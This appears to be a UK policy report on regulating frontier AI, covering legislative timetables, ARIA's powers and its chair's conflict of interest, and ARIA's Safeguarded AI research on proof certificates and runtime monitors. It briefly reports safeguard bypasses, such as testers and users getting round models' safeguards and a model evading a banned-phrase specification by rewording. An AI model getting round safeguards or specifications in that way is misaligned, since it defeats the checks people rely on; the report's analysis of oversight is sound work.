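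If a model can do a task that takes a person one working day, its successors could handle tasks of about three to eight working days by the time the first duty began under the fast timetable. Under the ordinary timetable, they could handle tasks of anywhere from just over three weeks to more than a year of full-time work. The figures for the slow timetable are too large to mean much, and are mainly a reason not to write detailed technical rules now for models in 2032.

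The yearly risks of 5% and 20% are only examples, and the real risk would probably rise as more people used agents. But comparing them helps in deciding how much speed matters. Moving from the ordinary timetable to the fast one raises the chance that the law comes first by 26 percentage points if the yearly risk is 20%, but by only 8 if it is 5%. Someone who believes the lower figure can reasonably want more time for consultation.

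Average trends are also a poor guide to when a particular danger will appear. Parliament could not have used a smooth curve to predict the month in which a model would first complete the Zero Energy range. Some measures also show safety improving. In the same trends report, AISI's testers needed about ten minutes to find a general way round one model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

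Forecasters disagree even more. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario in which AI outperformed the best human programmers by March 2027. By the end of 2025, the group had changed its forecast to a few years later. All these forecasts predate the jump in hacking ability that AISI recorded in 2026. The 50% date is a weak basis for a timetable because it moved by 13 years between surveys, but a 10% chance of such a large change is still a good reason to prepare.

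The other way for regulation to arrive in time is to slow AI development. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said on the same BBC programme as Reynolds that AI training should pause (Constantin reports both interviews). Britain cannot order a pause in other countries, so it has more control over how fast it makes its own laws.

### Preparing before the Act passes

A regulator can start work in shadow form, with staff and plans but no legal powers. The CMA set up a Digital Markets Unit in April 2021 and waited 45 months for its powers. When it got them in January 2025, it opened its investigation of Google search within two weeks. More than 15 months before the Online Safety Act passed, Ofcom's *Online Safety Bill* (2022) also set out a plan for enforcing it.

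A shadow team for frontier AI would be cheap. Twenty people at £130,000 each would cost £2.6 million a year, and AISI could lend a few testers. But good staff may get bored and leave if the bill stalls. Treasury rules also limit what a department can spend on a new body before MPs approve its bill at second reading. Parliament may also resent a team that has already decided how to use powers Parliament has not given it.

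Early preparation cannot keep a law on schedule if too much detail must be settled after it passes. Ofcom started early on the Online Safety Act but was still in the final phase of introducing it in October 2026, three years after Royal Assent, according to Bristows' *The Online Safety Act*.

Codes of practice can arrive sooner still. The government published interim codes on terrorism and child sexual abuse online in December 2020, according to Tech Policy Press' *The UK's Online Safety Bill*. That was more than four years before platforms had enforceable duties on illegal content. AISI could publish a draft code in spring 2027 on how developers should prepare a model for testing, then fix any parts that don't work before the code becomes binding.

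Until Parliament acts, though, a company can ignore the code or follow only the easy parts. A weak voluntary code can also become the starting point for the law, because companies will say they have already spent money complying with it. General principles can be agreed more quickly than a code, but they are also easier to ignore. A summit hosted by the King produced the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, two days before Reynolds rejected a testing law.

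### Duties that begin at once

An Act can contain a few simple duties that can take effect without regulations or codes. The Online Safety Act suggests how much time this could save. Its new criminal offences, such as sending threatening messages, took effect three months after Royal Assent. Its duties on illegal content took nearly 17 months, because Ofcom had to consult on codes and put them before Parliament. The UK government's explainer on the Act gives the steps and dates.

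A frontier AI Act could immediately require developers to tell AISI about a planned release, give it the model on request and report incidents within 24 hours. Under the ordinary timetable, duties that started three months after Royal Assent would begin in March 2029, before the last possible election date, instead of in September. The power to pause a release could wait for regulations, since it needs more careful limits.

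Simple duties are also crude, and the problems with compute thresholds and loosely defined incidents would be worst before anyone had written guidance. Low fines in the first year would make mistakes less costly, and the duty to notify would do little damage even if Parliament drew it too widely. A vague duty to "make models safe", with large fines from the first day, would be much worse because, as Reynolds fears, a cautious developer might delay its British launch until it knew what the duty meant.

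Ministers can also save time by asking Parliament for broad powers and filling in the details later. They tabled the cyber bill's AI clause within a week of announcing that they were looking at options. The drawback is the "very broad discretion" that Smith complained about. Some of the time saved in Parliament is also lost later, when officials have to write the missing details and consult on them.

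### Expiry dates and emergency powers

Parliament sometimes accepts a hurried law on condition that it expires. In 2014, after the EU's highest court struck down the European rules on keeping phone and internet records, ministers took a replacement, the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, through Parliament in four days. A year later, in a case brought by two MPs, the High Court ruled that part of the Act was unlawful. But the Act was due to expire at the end of 2016, so the government had to return with a fuller law that committees had time to examine.

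The usefulness of an expiry date depends on the debate before renewal. The Coronavirus Act 2020 took less than a week to pass and had a two-year limit, with a Commons vote every six months. MPs could only keep or reject its temporary powers as a package, and they kept them each time. A frontier AI law could also lapse because the government lost the renewal vote or ran out of time for it, which would be dangerous if a regulator was holding back a risky model. The law could keep existing pause orders in force for a few months after it expired. Companies would still complain, with some justification, that they could not plan beyond the next vote, though they already plan around models that go out of date much sooner.

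Without an Act, ministers would have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The government is reviewing that law and has asked for views on it (Crick, 2026, *Whole-of-society resilience*). The review could settle whether a model's capabilities alone can count as an emergency. Counting them would let ministers act quickly, but it would also stretch powers meant for floods and attacks to cover a prediction about what software might do.

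It would be safer to draft a short emergency bill and publish it in advance, so that MPs, developers and data centre operators could find its mistakes. It could define the order, name the minister and the court, and expire after six months. Parliament might then pass it in a day, as it did with the steel bill, because the drafting would already be done. The bill would work best against a system running in Britain.

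## What ARIA may do, and why funding research is kept apart from regulating

Parliament created ARIA to pay for research that other funders might find too risky, and it has no authority over a company that hasn't taken its money. It can still look like a candidate to regulate frontier AI, because a government short of time might prefer to use a body that already exists, and ARIA has technical staff, its own Act and more than £150 million a year to spend.

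### What the Act allows

Boris Johnson's government introduced the bill in March 2021, and it became the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 the following February. In the UK government's policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*, also from March 2021, ministers presented the agency as a complement to UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder. They broadly modelled it on DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet.

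ARIA can conduct scientific research, develop and exploit scientific knowledge, and collect, share and publish it. It can do this work itself or support others with grants, loans, prizes or investments in companies, in the UK or abroad. "Science" includes technology and the social sciences. ARIA must take into account the desirability of benefiting the UK through economic growth, innovation or a better quality of life.

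Section 3 of the Act lets ARIA give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but "carries a high risk of failure". It doesn't require ARIA to do so, although the agency's chair wrote in its latest annual report that the Act "mandates" a high appetite for risk. The section mainly protects ARIA from the complaint that a project wasted public money just because it failed.

Ministers can influence ARIA in several ways. They provide its grant and can attach conditions, including repayment. They appoint the chair and most of the other non-executive board members, and can remove them on any grounds they consider appropriate. ARIA must also give ministers any information they request about it, including information it has promised to keep confidential, unless data protection law or legal privilege prevents it.

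Ministers can also give ARIA directions in the interests of national security, and ARIA must obey them. A minister could probably use a direction to stop ARIA funding a laboratory with links to a hostile state. But a direction can only concern how ARIA exercises its existing functions, so ministers couldn't use one to turn ARIA into a regulator.

Until late February 2032, ministers would need a new Act to abolish ARIA. After that they can do so by regulations, if they consult ARIA first and both Houses of Parliament approve. The ten-year wait gives researchers some assurance that a long project will survive a change of government, though ministers could still cut the grant.

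### No power over AI developers

| What an overseer might need to do | What ARIA's Act provides |
|---|---|
| Obtain a model | Only conditions attached to ARIA's own support |
| Set rules for the industry | Nothing; ministers hold the powers to make regulations, which mostly concern ARIA itself |
| Fine a company | Nothing; the Act creates no penalties for developers |
| Halt a release | Nothing, though ARIA can stop or reclaim its own funding |

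Suppose ARIA's staff suspect that an unreleased American model can guide a novice through making a virus. They can ask the developer to let them test it, but a developer that has no agreement with ARIA can ignore the request. If the developer had accepted a £2 million grant on condition that it shared the model, and then refused, ARIA could ask for the money back, but a company worth billions could repay it and release the model anyway.

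The Act lets ARIA do anything that appears "necessary or expedient" for its functions. The examples it gives are borrowing money, buying land, accepting gifts, forming partnerships and setting up companies. A clause like this gives a public body the practical means to do its job, but it does not let the body impose duties on other people, because that normally requires clear authority from Parliament.

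ARIA could lawfully test a model that a developer volunteered, because testing is research. It would depend on the developer's consent, as AISI does, but without AISI's three years of experience. Parliament could amend the Act to add enforcement powers, but it would have to write all the duties, penalties and appeals that a new regulator would need.

### Money, leadership and programme directors

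ARIA began with a government commitment of £800 million, according to ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?*. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026) records spending of £152.3 million in the year to March 2026, about five times the previous year's total and within a limit of £183.9 million. Research and development accounted for £128.5 million of the spending. At the end of the year, ARIA had 86 staff and multi-year funding agreements worth £514.1 million.

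Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who specialises in cyber security and previously led a large office at DARPA, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. DSIT sponsored ARIA until the department was abolished in July, and ARIA now names the business department, BIST, as its sponsor. ARIA and AISI therefore answer to different departments.

Most research funders ask panels of experts to score applications, which tends to favour ideas that nobody on the panel strongly dislikes. ARIA instead hires scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs as programme directors and relies much more on their individual judgement. Each director picks an "opportunity space", an area of research that looks important but neglected, and designs a multi-year programme within it. Once ARIA approves the programme, teams can apply for funding. The director then follows their progress closely and can expand, redirect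 or stop the work.

By March 2026 ARIA had approved 15 programmes, on subjects from mitochondria and respiratory viruses to cheaper AI hardware and AI safety. They supported more than 200 teams. Universities received 38% of the money awarded during the year, and companies 21%.

Ministers do not choose the projects. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which sets out how the agency and its sponsor work together, promises ARIA "maximum autonomy" in choosing its research. Research Professional News' *Officials are “trying to protect” new agency from themselves* reports that Sarah Hodgetts, a senior official involved in setting up the agency, said ministers in Westminster and the devolved governments had "signed in blood" to protect that independence.

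### Freedom of information and procurement

ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone ask most public bodies for the records they hold. Ministers argued in 2021 that answering requests would distract a small agency, but DARPA, the American agency ARIA is modelled on, is subject to the equivalent US law.

The framework agreement still requires ARIA to name everyone who receives programme funding, unless national security prevents it, and to publish figures for its running costs and the regions it funds. Its sponsor department remains subject to the Freedom of Information Act and may release what it holds about ARIA, but ARIA does not have to supply documents to help the department answer a request. ARIA is subject to the separate rules on environmental information, and has answered a question under them about its duty to protect biodiversity.

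A member of the public can find out which university received a grant, but has no legal right to see the emails about why ARIA turned down another applicant. This secrecy may be tolerable for research grants, since the losing applicant can look for money elsewhere. It would be much harder to defend if the emails were about why an official had let a company release a dangerous model.

ARIA is also exempt from the rules that make most public bodies advertise larger contracts and let suppliers compete for them. The 2022 Act exempted it from the procurement regulations then in force, and the Procurement Act 2023 kept the exemption. ARIA can therefore hire a specialist quickly. At the end of 2025–26, ARIA (2026) planned to award a £200,000 contract directly to a consultant on tactile sensing. It sometimes compares suppliers anyway, and listed a "market assessment" for a £3.1 million contract on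 atmospheric platforms.

### Promoting and policing nuclear power

Even an honest body that wants an industry to succeed has a reason to doubt evidence that would slow the industry down. An engineer who has spent ten years on a reactor design will probably believe in it, and a manager with a construction target will be inclined to agree. Outsiders also can't tell whether the body's reassurances are based on evidence or hope, so even its correct decisions are hard to trust.

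The United States learned to keep promotion and regulation apart from its experience with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the wartime atomic programme in 1947. The AEC made nuclear weapons and ran national laboratories. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. The AEC separated its regulatory staff from its other staff in 1961, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both.

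At hearings that began in 1972, researchers from the US Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) own laboratories questioned the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. Critics accused managers of suppressing such doubts. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over weapons and the development of nuclear power.

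The split did not change everyone's attitudes, partly because many of the NRC's staff came from the AEC. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

Britain had an earlier warning in October 1957, when a reactor that made plutonium for weapons caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, and the authorities had to destroy contaminated milk from farms across a wide area. The UK Atomic Energy Authority ran the site, and Sir William Penney, who led the inquiry into the fire, sat on the Authority's board. The government kept the full report secret until 1988.

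Parliament passed a nuclear licensing law in 1959, and the government set up an inspectorate to enforce it. But the law exempted the Authority's own sites, so inspectors had no licensing power over Windscale until a new company took over the site in 1971. The inspectorate began inside the Ministry of Power, which was responsible for expanding nuclear energy. It joined the Health and Safety Executive in 1975, and its successor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, became an independent statutory body only in 2014, more than half a century after the fire.

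Similarly, the Department of Energy was both encouraging North Sea oil production and regulating its safety when the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. The public inquiry recommended moving safety regulation to the Health and Safety Executive, and the government did so in 1991.

### How well the nuclear comparison fits ARIA

ARIA plays a much smaller part in the AI industry than the AEC played in the nuclear industry. The AEC controlled nuclear materials and paid for much of the technology that private reactors used, while frontier AI companies raise their own money and barely need ARIA. Renting chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million, by the earlier estimate, which is most of what ARIA spends on research in a year. ARIA also spends much of its money on subjects that have little to do with AI.

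ARIA has a mild version of the same conflict. Its Act requires it to consider economic growth and innovation, it pays for work intended to make large AI systems cheaper to run, and it can buy shares in companies. If ARIA owned part of a start-up and also decided whether the start-up could release a model, a refusal might reduce the value of ARIA's investment. Its programme directors would also have to judge teams they had chosen and spent years encouraging.

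Under the American precedent, a regulator can still do research. The law that created the NRC also gave it a research office, so that it could check safety claims without relying on the industry or the agency developing reactors. An AI regulator might reasonably fund studies of how to test models or detect deception, but it should not also be responsible for the success of the companies it regulates.

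The comparison fits BIST better than ARIA. BIST is responsible for AI policy as well as for business growth and Sovereign AI, the government's effort to build up British AI companies. Its secretary of state, Jonathan Reynolds, may be right that compulsory testing would put access to models at risk, but a minister with those responsibilities has an obvious reason to weigh that risk heavily. A frontier regulator inside BIST would be in much the same position as the early nuclear inspectorate in the Ministry of Power.

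A shared department is less of a problem if the regulator is a separate body with its own legal powers. Before it was abolished, DSIT (2026) listed both ARIA and the data protection regulator among its public bodies. Ministers could keep ARIA and a frontier AI regulator under one department, as long as neither the department nor ARIA could overrule the regulator's decision on a particular model.

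### A funder's habits and an overseer's needs

| ARIA's trait | Why it suits a funder | What an overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| High tolerance of failure | One success can pay for many failures | Caution, because one missed danger can do irreversible harm |
| Exemption from freedom of information | Staff spend less time on requests | Published reasons that companies and the public can challenge |
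| Freedom from ministers | Politicians cannot pick favourite projects | Independence in each case, within limits Parliament has approved |
| Directors choose what interests them | Unusual ideas get a chance | Attention to every company the law covers, on equal terms |
| Close links with companies | Researchers get tools and routes to market | Distance from the companies it judges |

Simple arithmetic shows why tolerance of failure suits only one of these jobs. Suppose a funder backs 20 independent projects, each with a 5% chance of a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough is:

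1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A 64% chance that at least one of 20 projects succeeds is good for a funder, even though about 19 of them will probably fail. But if an overseer assesses 20 dangerous models, with a 5% chance of missing the danger in each, the chance of missing at least one is also 64%, which would be terrible.

ARIA's framework agreement limits its unusual appetite for risk to research, and calls for a more conventional approach to legal, operational and information risks. Its managers could presumably learn to be cautious about AI models as well. But if ARIA also regulated them, its managers would be running two organisations with opposite measures of success, and would have to keep the habits of one from spreading to the other.

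A regulator would also need to keep some information secret, such as details of models' safeguards. The Freedom of Information Act already has exemptions for national security, law enforcement and commercial interests, so a regulator could protect that information without being exempt from the whole Act.

ARIA's freedom from ministers is the trait most worth copying in an AI regulator, which would also need protection from a minister who wants a particular answer. But ARIA mostly decides who gets money, while a regulator's decisions can block a company's launch or endanger the public. A regulator would therefore need an appeals process and limits approved by Parliament, and ARIA's Act contains neither.

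ARIA's links with industry help its researchers. Google DeepMind gives them AI tools through an unpaid partnership, and DeepMind's chief executive, Sir Demis Hassabis, is one of ARIA's external advisers. Max Jaderberg, an ARIA board member, is chief AI officer at Isomorphic Labs, which is also owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. ARIA publishes its board members' interests, and such links are common at research funders. If ARIA also decided whether Google could release its next Gemini model, most of these links would probably have to end.

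### Matt Clifford's roles

Matt Clifford, who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, was ARIA's first chair. While chairing it, he also advised two prime ministers on AI. In 2023 he represented Rishi Sunak in preparing the Bletchley summit. He then wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Keir Starmer's government published in January 2025, and worked for a time as Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities.

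The two kinds of work sometimes had different aims. The Bletchley summit was about the dangers of frontier AI, while the action plan was mainly about building and using more of it. The plan also suggested that, if existing regulators were too slow to support innovation, the government might consider a central body with a higher tolerance of risk and the power to license AI trials. Such a body would have combined promotion and licensing, as the AEC did.

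The public record of those years shows that Clifford held several influential posts at once, but not that he directed ARIA's money to a company he favoured or improperly used his access as an adviser to help the agency. Government often appoints people who already hold other roles, because few people know both the technology and Whitehall. The drawback is that one person's assumptions can shape what the state funds, how ministers see the industry and how they think about regulating it.

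The conflict became sharper in 2026, when Clifford joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, the science minister said officials learned of Clifford's plan on 31 July and agreed in August that he could remain ARIA's chair (McDonald, 2026). The conditions were that he stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and not use ARIA's information to help the company.

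The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calling the appointment "a clear conflict of interest" because much of ARIA's research involves AI. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day.

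Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, notes that the Guardian described Clifford as forced out of ARIA under pressure from senior MPs, while Clifford said he did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. Both could be true. An openDemocracy opinion piece, *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026), raised a different concern, that British start-ups would now be competing against the well-connected adviser who was supposed to champion them.

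McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November while BIST began looking for a successor. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. These conditions were stricter than a promise by Clifford to recuse himself, but ARIA had to give up possible work with a leading AI company because of its chair's other job.

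McDonald described the safeguards in some detail but did not answer Onwurah's question about when a conflict would be too serious for safeguards to manage. He said officials had followed the general code of conduct for board members and would look at ways to strengthen the process. He did not mention that the Act that set up ARIA also lets ministers make regulations on how the agency handles conflicts. The framework agreement makes the chair responsible for ensuring that ARIA has a robust policy on conflicts, which is awkward when the conflict is the chair's own.

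Having a chair step out of decisions that affect Anthropic can work at ARIA, because most of the research programmes it funds don't affect the company. It would hardly work at a frontier AI regulator, which might oversee only a dozen companies. Even a decision to delay a model from Google or OpenAI would help Anthropic as their competitor, so the chair could take part in very few decisions.

### ARIA's accountability to Parliament

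MPs generally welcomed ARIA in 2021 but questioned its purpose, membership and accountability, especially its exemption from freedom of information law, according to a House of Lords briefing on the bill. Parliament kept the exemption and relied on other checks. ARIA must send ministers an annual report, which they put before Parliament, and the head of the National Audit Office audits ARIA's accounts. The Commons Public Accounts Committee can summon the chief executive to explain how ARIA spends public money. People can also complain about maladministration to the parliamentary ombudsman through their MP.

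ARIA reports that its external auditors gave it a clean opinion, which is good evidence that its accounts are reliable. But a financial audit is not designed to show whether ARIA picked the right research, or whether the government should have let its chair take a job at an AI company.

ARIA spent £31.7 million less than its limit in 2025–26. It said it does not try to spend its full allowance, and adjusts funding as it learns which projects are working. That is sensible for a funder of risky research, since a director who has to spend the whole budget has less reason to stop a failing project. But it also makes ARIA harder to judge from outside, because an underspend could result from good decisions to stop projects or from delays in deciding to start them. ARIA does publish some unflattering results, including that five of its eight new programmes missed its target for geographical diversity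 in the preparatory work.

Peers have been more concerned about where the benefits go. On 8 September, the day after Clifford announced his resignation, a Lords committee pressed Fisher on ARIA's partnerships with American organisations. According to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026), Fisher replied that the benefits outweighed the risks and that keeping science companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility". ARIA's figures partly support her, since about 85% of the money it awarded in 2025–26 went to recipients in the UK. But a company that receives its grant in Britain can later move or be sold abroad.

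The framework agreement between ARIA and DSIT was due for review by January 2026, but the annual report that Fisher signed in July still refers to the February 2023 version. DSIT closed two weeks after she signed the report. BIST needs to agree its own terms with ARIA, and could use them to take responsibility for a chair's conflicts of interest away from the chair.

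## Using ARIA's AI research in oversight

ARIA has no power over AI developers, but it funds research that could help a regulator check their claims. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme funds research into ways to prove mathematically that a system will behave safely. Scaling Trust, backed by nearly £50 million, funds research into ways for AI agents to deal with one another securely. Both could complement AISI's tests, because a model can pass every test and still have a fault that the tests weren't designed to find.

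### How Safeguarded AI would work

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. It gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before launch but whose safeguards users got round within a day. David Dalrymple was then running Safeguarded AI, and his co-authors included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper compares AI to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% a decade once engineers understood the theory better.

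ARIA's version of the idea has four steps:

1. People, usually with help from AI, write a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and of what could happen after each action.
2. They write a safety specification, which states in the same mathematical language which outcomes are unacceptable and how unlikely they must be.
3. An AI system proposes a controller, the program that will make the decisions.
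4. An AI system searches for a proof certificate showing that the controller meets the specification in the world model. A small, simple program checks the certificate.

The last step works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. The checker will reject an invalid proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that produced it. People do have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification, so human experts need to be able to read all three. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original plan, called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper" because an AI system could act only within limits it had been proved to respect.

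Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods of checking AI systems on a scale from 0 to 10. Standard test suites score 2, and automated attacks on a model score 4 or 5, depending on whether the attacking tool can see the model's internal workings. They think strong guarantees start at 8, where the method shows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

### A proof for a power-grid controller

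Britain's electricity grid will soon include millions of car chargers, heat pumps and batteries. According to *ARIA SAGEflex*, PSAL Oxford's page about a university project that ARIA funds, AI could coordinate these devices, but grid operators won't adopt the leading technique because it lacks safety guarantees.

Suppose an operator wants an AI system to decide when 100,000 home batteries charge and discharge. The grid has to keep its frequency near 50 hertz, within normal legal limits of 49.5 and 50.5. The world model would describe how much demand can change in five minutes, how often power stations fail and how quickly the batteries respond. The specification might require that the chance of the frequency leaving the limits during the next day be at most one in a million. The controller would be a neural network trained in a simulation.

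One kind of certificate is a danger score for every possible state of the grid. The score is never negative. It is 1 in the normal starting state and at least 1,000,000 whenever the frequency is outside the limits. With this controller in charge, the average score one step later is never higher than the score now. It then follows that:

chance of leaving the limits ≤ starting score ÷ lowest score outside the limits = 1 ÷ 1,000,000

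The same reasoning shows that a gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow and never gets better than fair odds has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching £1 million, whatever their strategy. An AI system can search for a suitable score, and the checker only has to confirm that the score obeys the rules in every state the model allows.

But the proof is about the model of the grid, so it says nothing about what happens if the model is wrong:

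total risk ≤ proved risk + chance that the model is wrong

| Proved risk | Chance that the model is wrong | Upper limit on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1001% |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger hardly changes the upper limit on total risk, while making the model ten times more reliable cuts it by almost 90%. The real risk may be well below this limit, because a wrong model does not always lead to an accident. Still, an operator who sees a 1% chance that the model is wrong should spend money on improving the model before asking for a better proof.

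A power cut on 9 August 2019 shows what such a mistake can look like. After a lightning strike, an offshore wind farm and a gas power station both lost output, and more small generators than expected disconnected. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and more than a million customers lost power. A world model that underestimated how many small generators would disconnect could have supported a valid proof that such a power cut would almost never happen.

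Errors also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this:

chance that the guarantee holds ≥ (1 − chance of a model error per step)^(number of steps)

If the controller acts every five minutes and the chance of an error is one in 100,000 each time, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.7% over a day but only 35% over a year. Issuing a new certificate every morning would not help by itself, because the daily probabilities still multiply to 35% over a year. Engineers would also have to use each day's data to correct the model.

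For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues also want software that monitors the running system for signs that the model is wrong. A grid operator can't just switch off a faulty controller, so a simpler backup has to take over. If the monitor caught 95% of model errors in time, a 1% chance of a wrong model would leave about a 0.05% chance of a missed error, plus the risk that the backup failed. A regulator might learn more from a test of the monitor than from a longer proof.

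### Harms that are hard to specify

The grid is a favourable case because engineers understand the physics and the law already sets the limits. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. The specification would have to define harm, and the world model would have to predict what different people would do with the advice. For a model that might help a novice make a virus, someone would have to write down what the novice already knows, what equipment is available and how much help is too much.

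An easier substitute can fail once an AI system has a reason to get round it. For example, a model could get round a specification that bans a list of dangerous phrases by giving the same instructions in other words. An accurate world model is not enough for safety either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, finds that errors in a system's sensors, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions.

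Scale is also a problem. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), researchers have proved exact safety properties of a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, but such methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. They also need full access to the network's weights. Frontier models are far larger, and a developer might refuse to hand over the weights.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model they are at least written down. For a regulator, this is their best argument, because an official can challenge a written assumption about small generators but not an unstated one. They add that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the proof covers everything a person might do, for example, the model does not have to predict what the person will do. But if a model allows for too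 many possibilities, it may be impossible to prove anything useful.

They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough. This is less convincing, because a system may act successfully on knowledge that neither it nor its developers can write down in a form people can audit.

The frontier model can write a small controller or program, and the proof need only cover that output, not the model itself. This makes the method more practical, but a proof about a grid controller would give AISI very little evidence about whether the frontier model that wrote it was safe to release.

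Narrow proofs could still reduce a danger from AI by securing other equipment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These would make it harder for a novice with a helpful chatbot to obtain the material for a virus. Someone would still have to keep the list of pathogens up to date and deal with older machines that lacked the protection.

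### What changed in 2025 and 2026

| | Plan in 2024 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Director | David Dalrymple | Nora Ammann, with Dalrymple as technical adviser |
| Main aim | Show that powerful AI can work usefully inside a gatekeeper | Use many AI agents to model and verify critical software and physical systems |
| Structure | Modelling tools, machine learning, applications | Tools, applications |
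| Demonstrations | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later |
| Hoped-for effect | International agreement to use gatekeepers | A society that is harder to attack |

ARIA had set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part, and paid for up to five teams to prepare bids. It cancelled the competition in late 2025, shortly before the final applications were due. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the latest frontier models had all been more capable than expected, so many of the skills ARIA was about to pay for would probably be developed anyway. Dalrymple also thought ARIA was more likely than not to reject every bid. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools.

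Cancelling a competition that late was hard on the bidders, but it probably avoided wasting £18 million.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though it let the first-round projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the original plan had left open the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, but that they have since done so. Ammann adds in the current plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely.

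The programme has therefore become less relevant to frontier regulation in one way, because its purpose has changed from limiting what powerful AI could do to mainly strengthening the systems that AI might attack. This looks like a sensible response to events, since Britain can improve its own software without anyone else's agreement, but it leaves control of frontier models to other people.

### Proofs for software, and the results so far

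Software suits formal proof better than most things because people designed it and can describe exactly what it should do. In 2009 researchers completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. DARPA later used verified software in vehicles including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood determined attacks by professional hackers. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led the DARPA work.

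AI is making proofs much easier to produce. In a 2025 test of 12,504 specifications, ordinary language models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a team of AI agents proved 4,257 statements in about 16 days, with no human help after the start. The system is called Aria but is unrelated to the agency. The statements came from an existing software library, so the agents did not have to decide what was worth proving, which is often the harder problem for a real system.

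In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for teams to build and prove security-critical software, such as components that protect the networks of power and water companies. Under its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), three to six teams would get about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. They would spend six weeks building software and writing the proofs. A separate team would then spend a week trying to break into it, and everyone would spend another week reviewing the result before starting again. The attackers could not belong to an organisation that was also building the software.

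The attacks matter because a proof covers only what is in the specification. The call excludes phishing, misconfigured systems and physical interference, and estimates that attacks on software alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime. Ammann accepts in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof is worth little if its specification is poor or its assumptions are false, and that getting both right for a real system is still difficult.

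ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September, but in early December its *Safeguarded AI* funding page still said ARIA would announce the winners "in the coming months", so the cyber work has no published results yet.

The earlier projects have made useful progress. HASH, a start-up working on drug supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes, and is now testing tools with companies. The Oxford grid project has published a method for coordinating large numbers of devices, and another that lets AI data centres help stabilise the grid by limiting their power use. But neither project has reported a controller with a proof certificate running on a real network. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves about a year to produce one.

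### Scaling Trust

A model that behaves well alone may behave differently when it deals with other agents. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent negotiates with a drug supplier's agent. The hospital wants to tell the supplier how many doses it needs without revealing which patients they are for, and it wants a record of the agreed price that neither side can alter. Each side can test its own agent thoroughly without discovering that the two together leak a patient's name.

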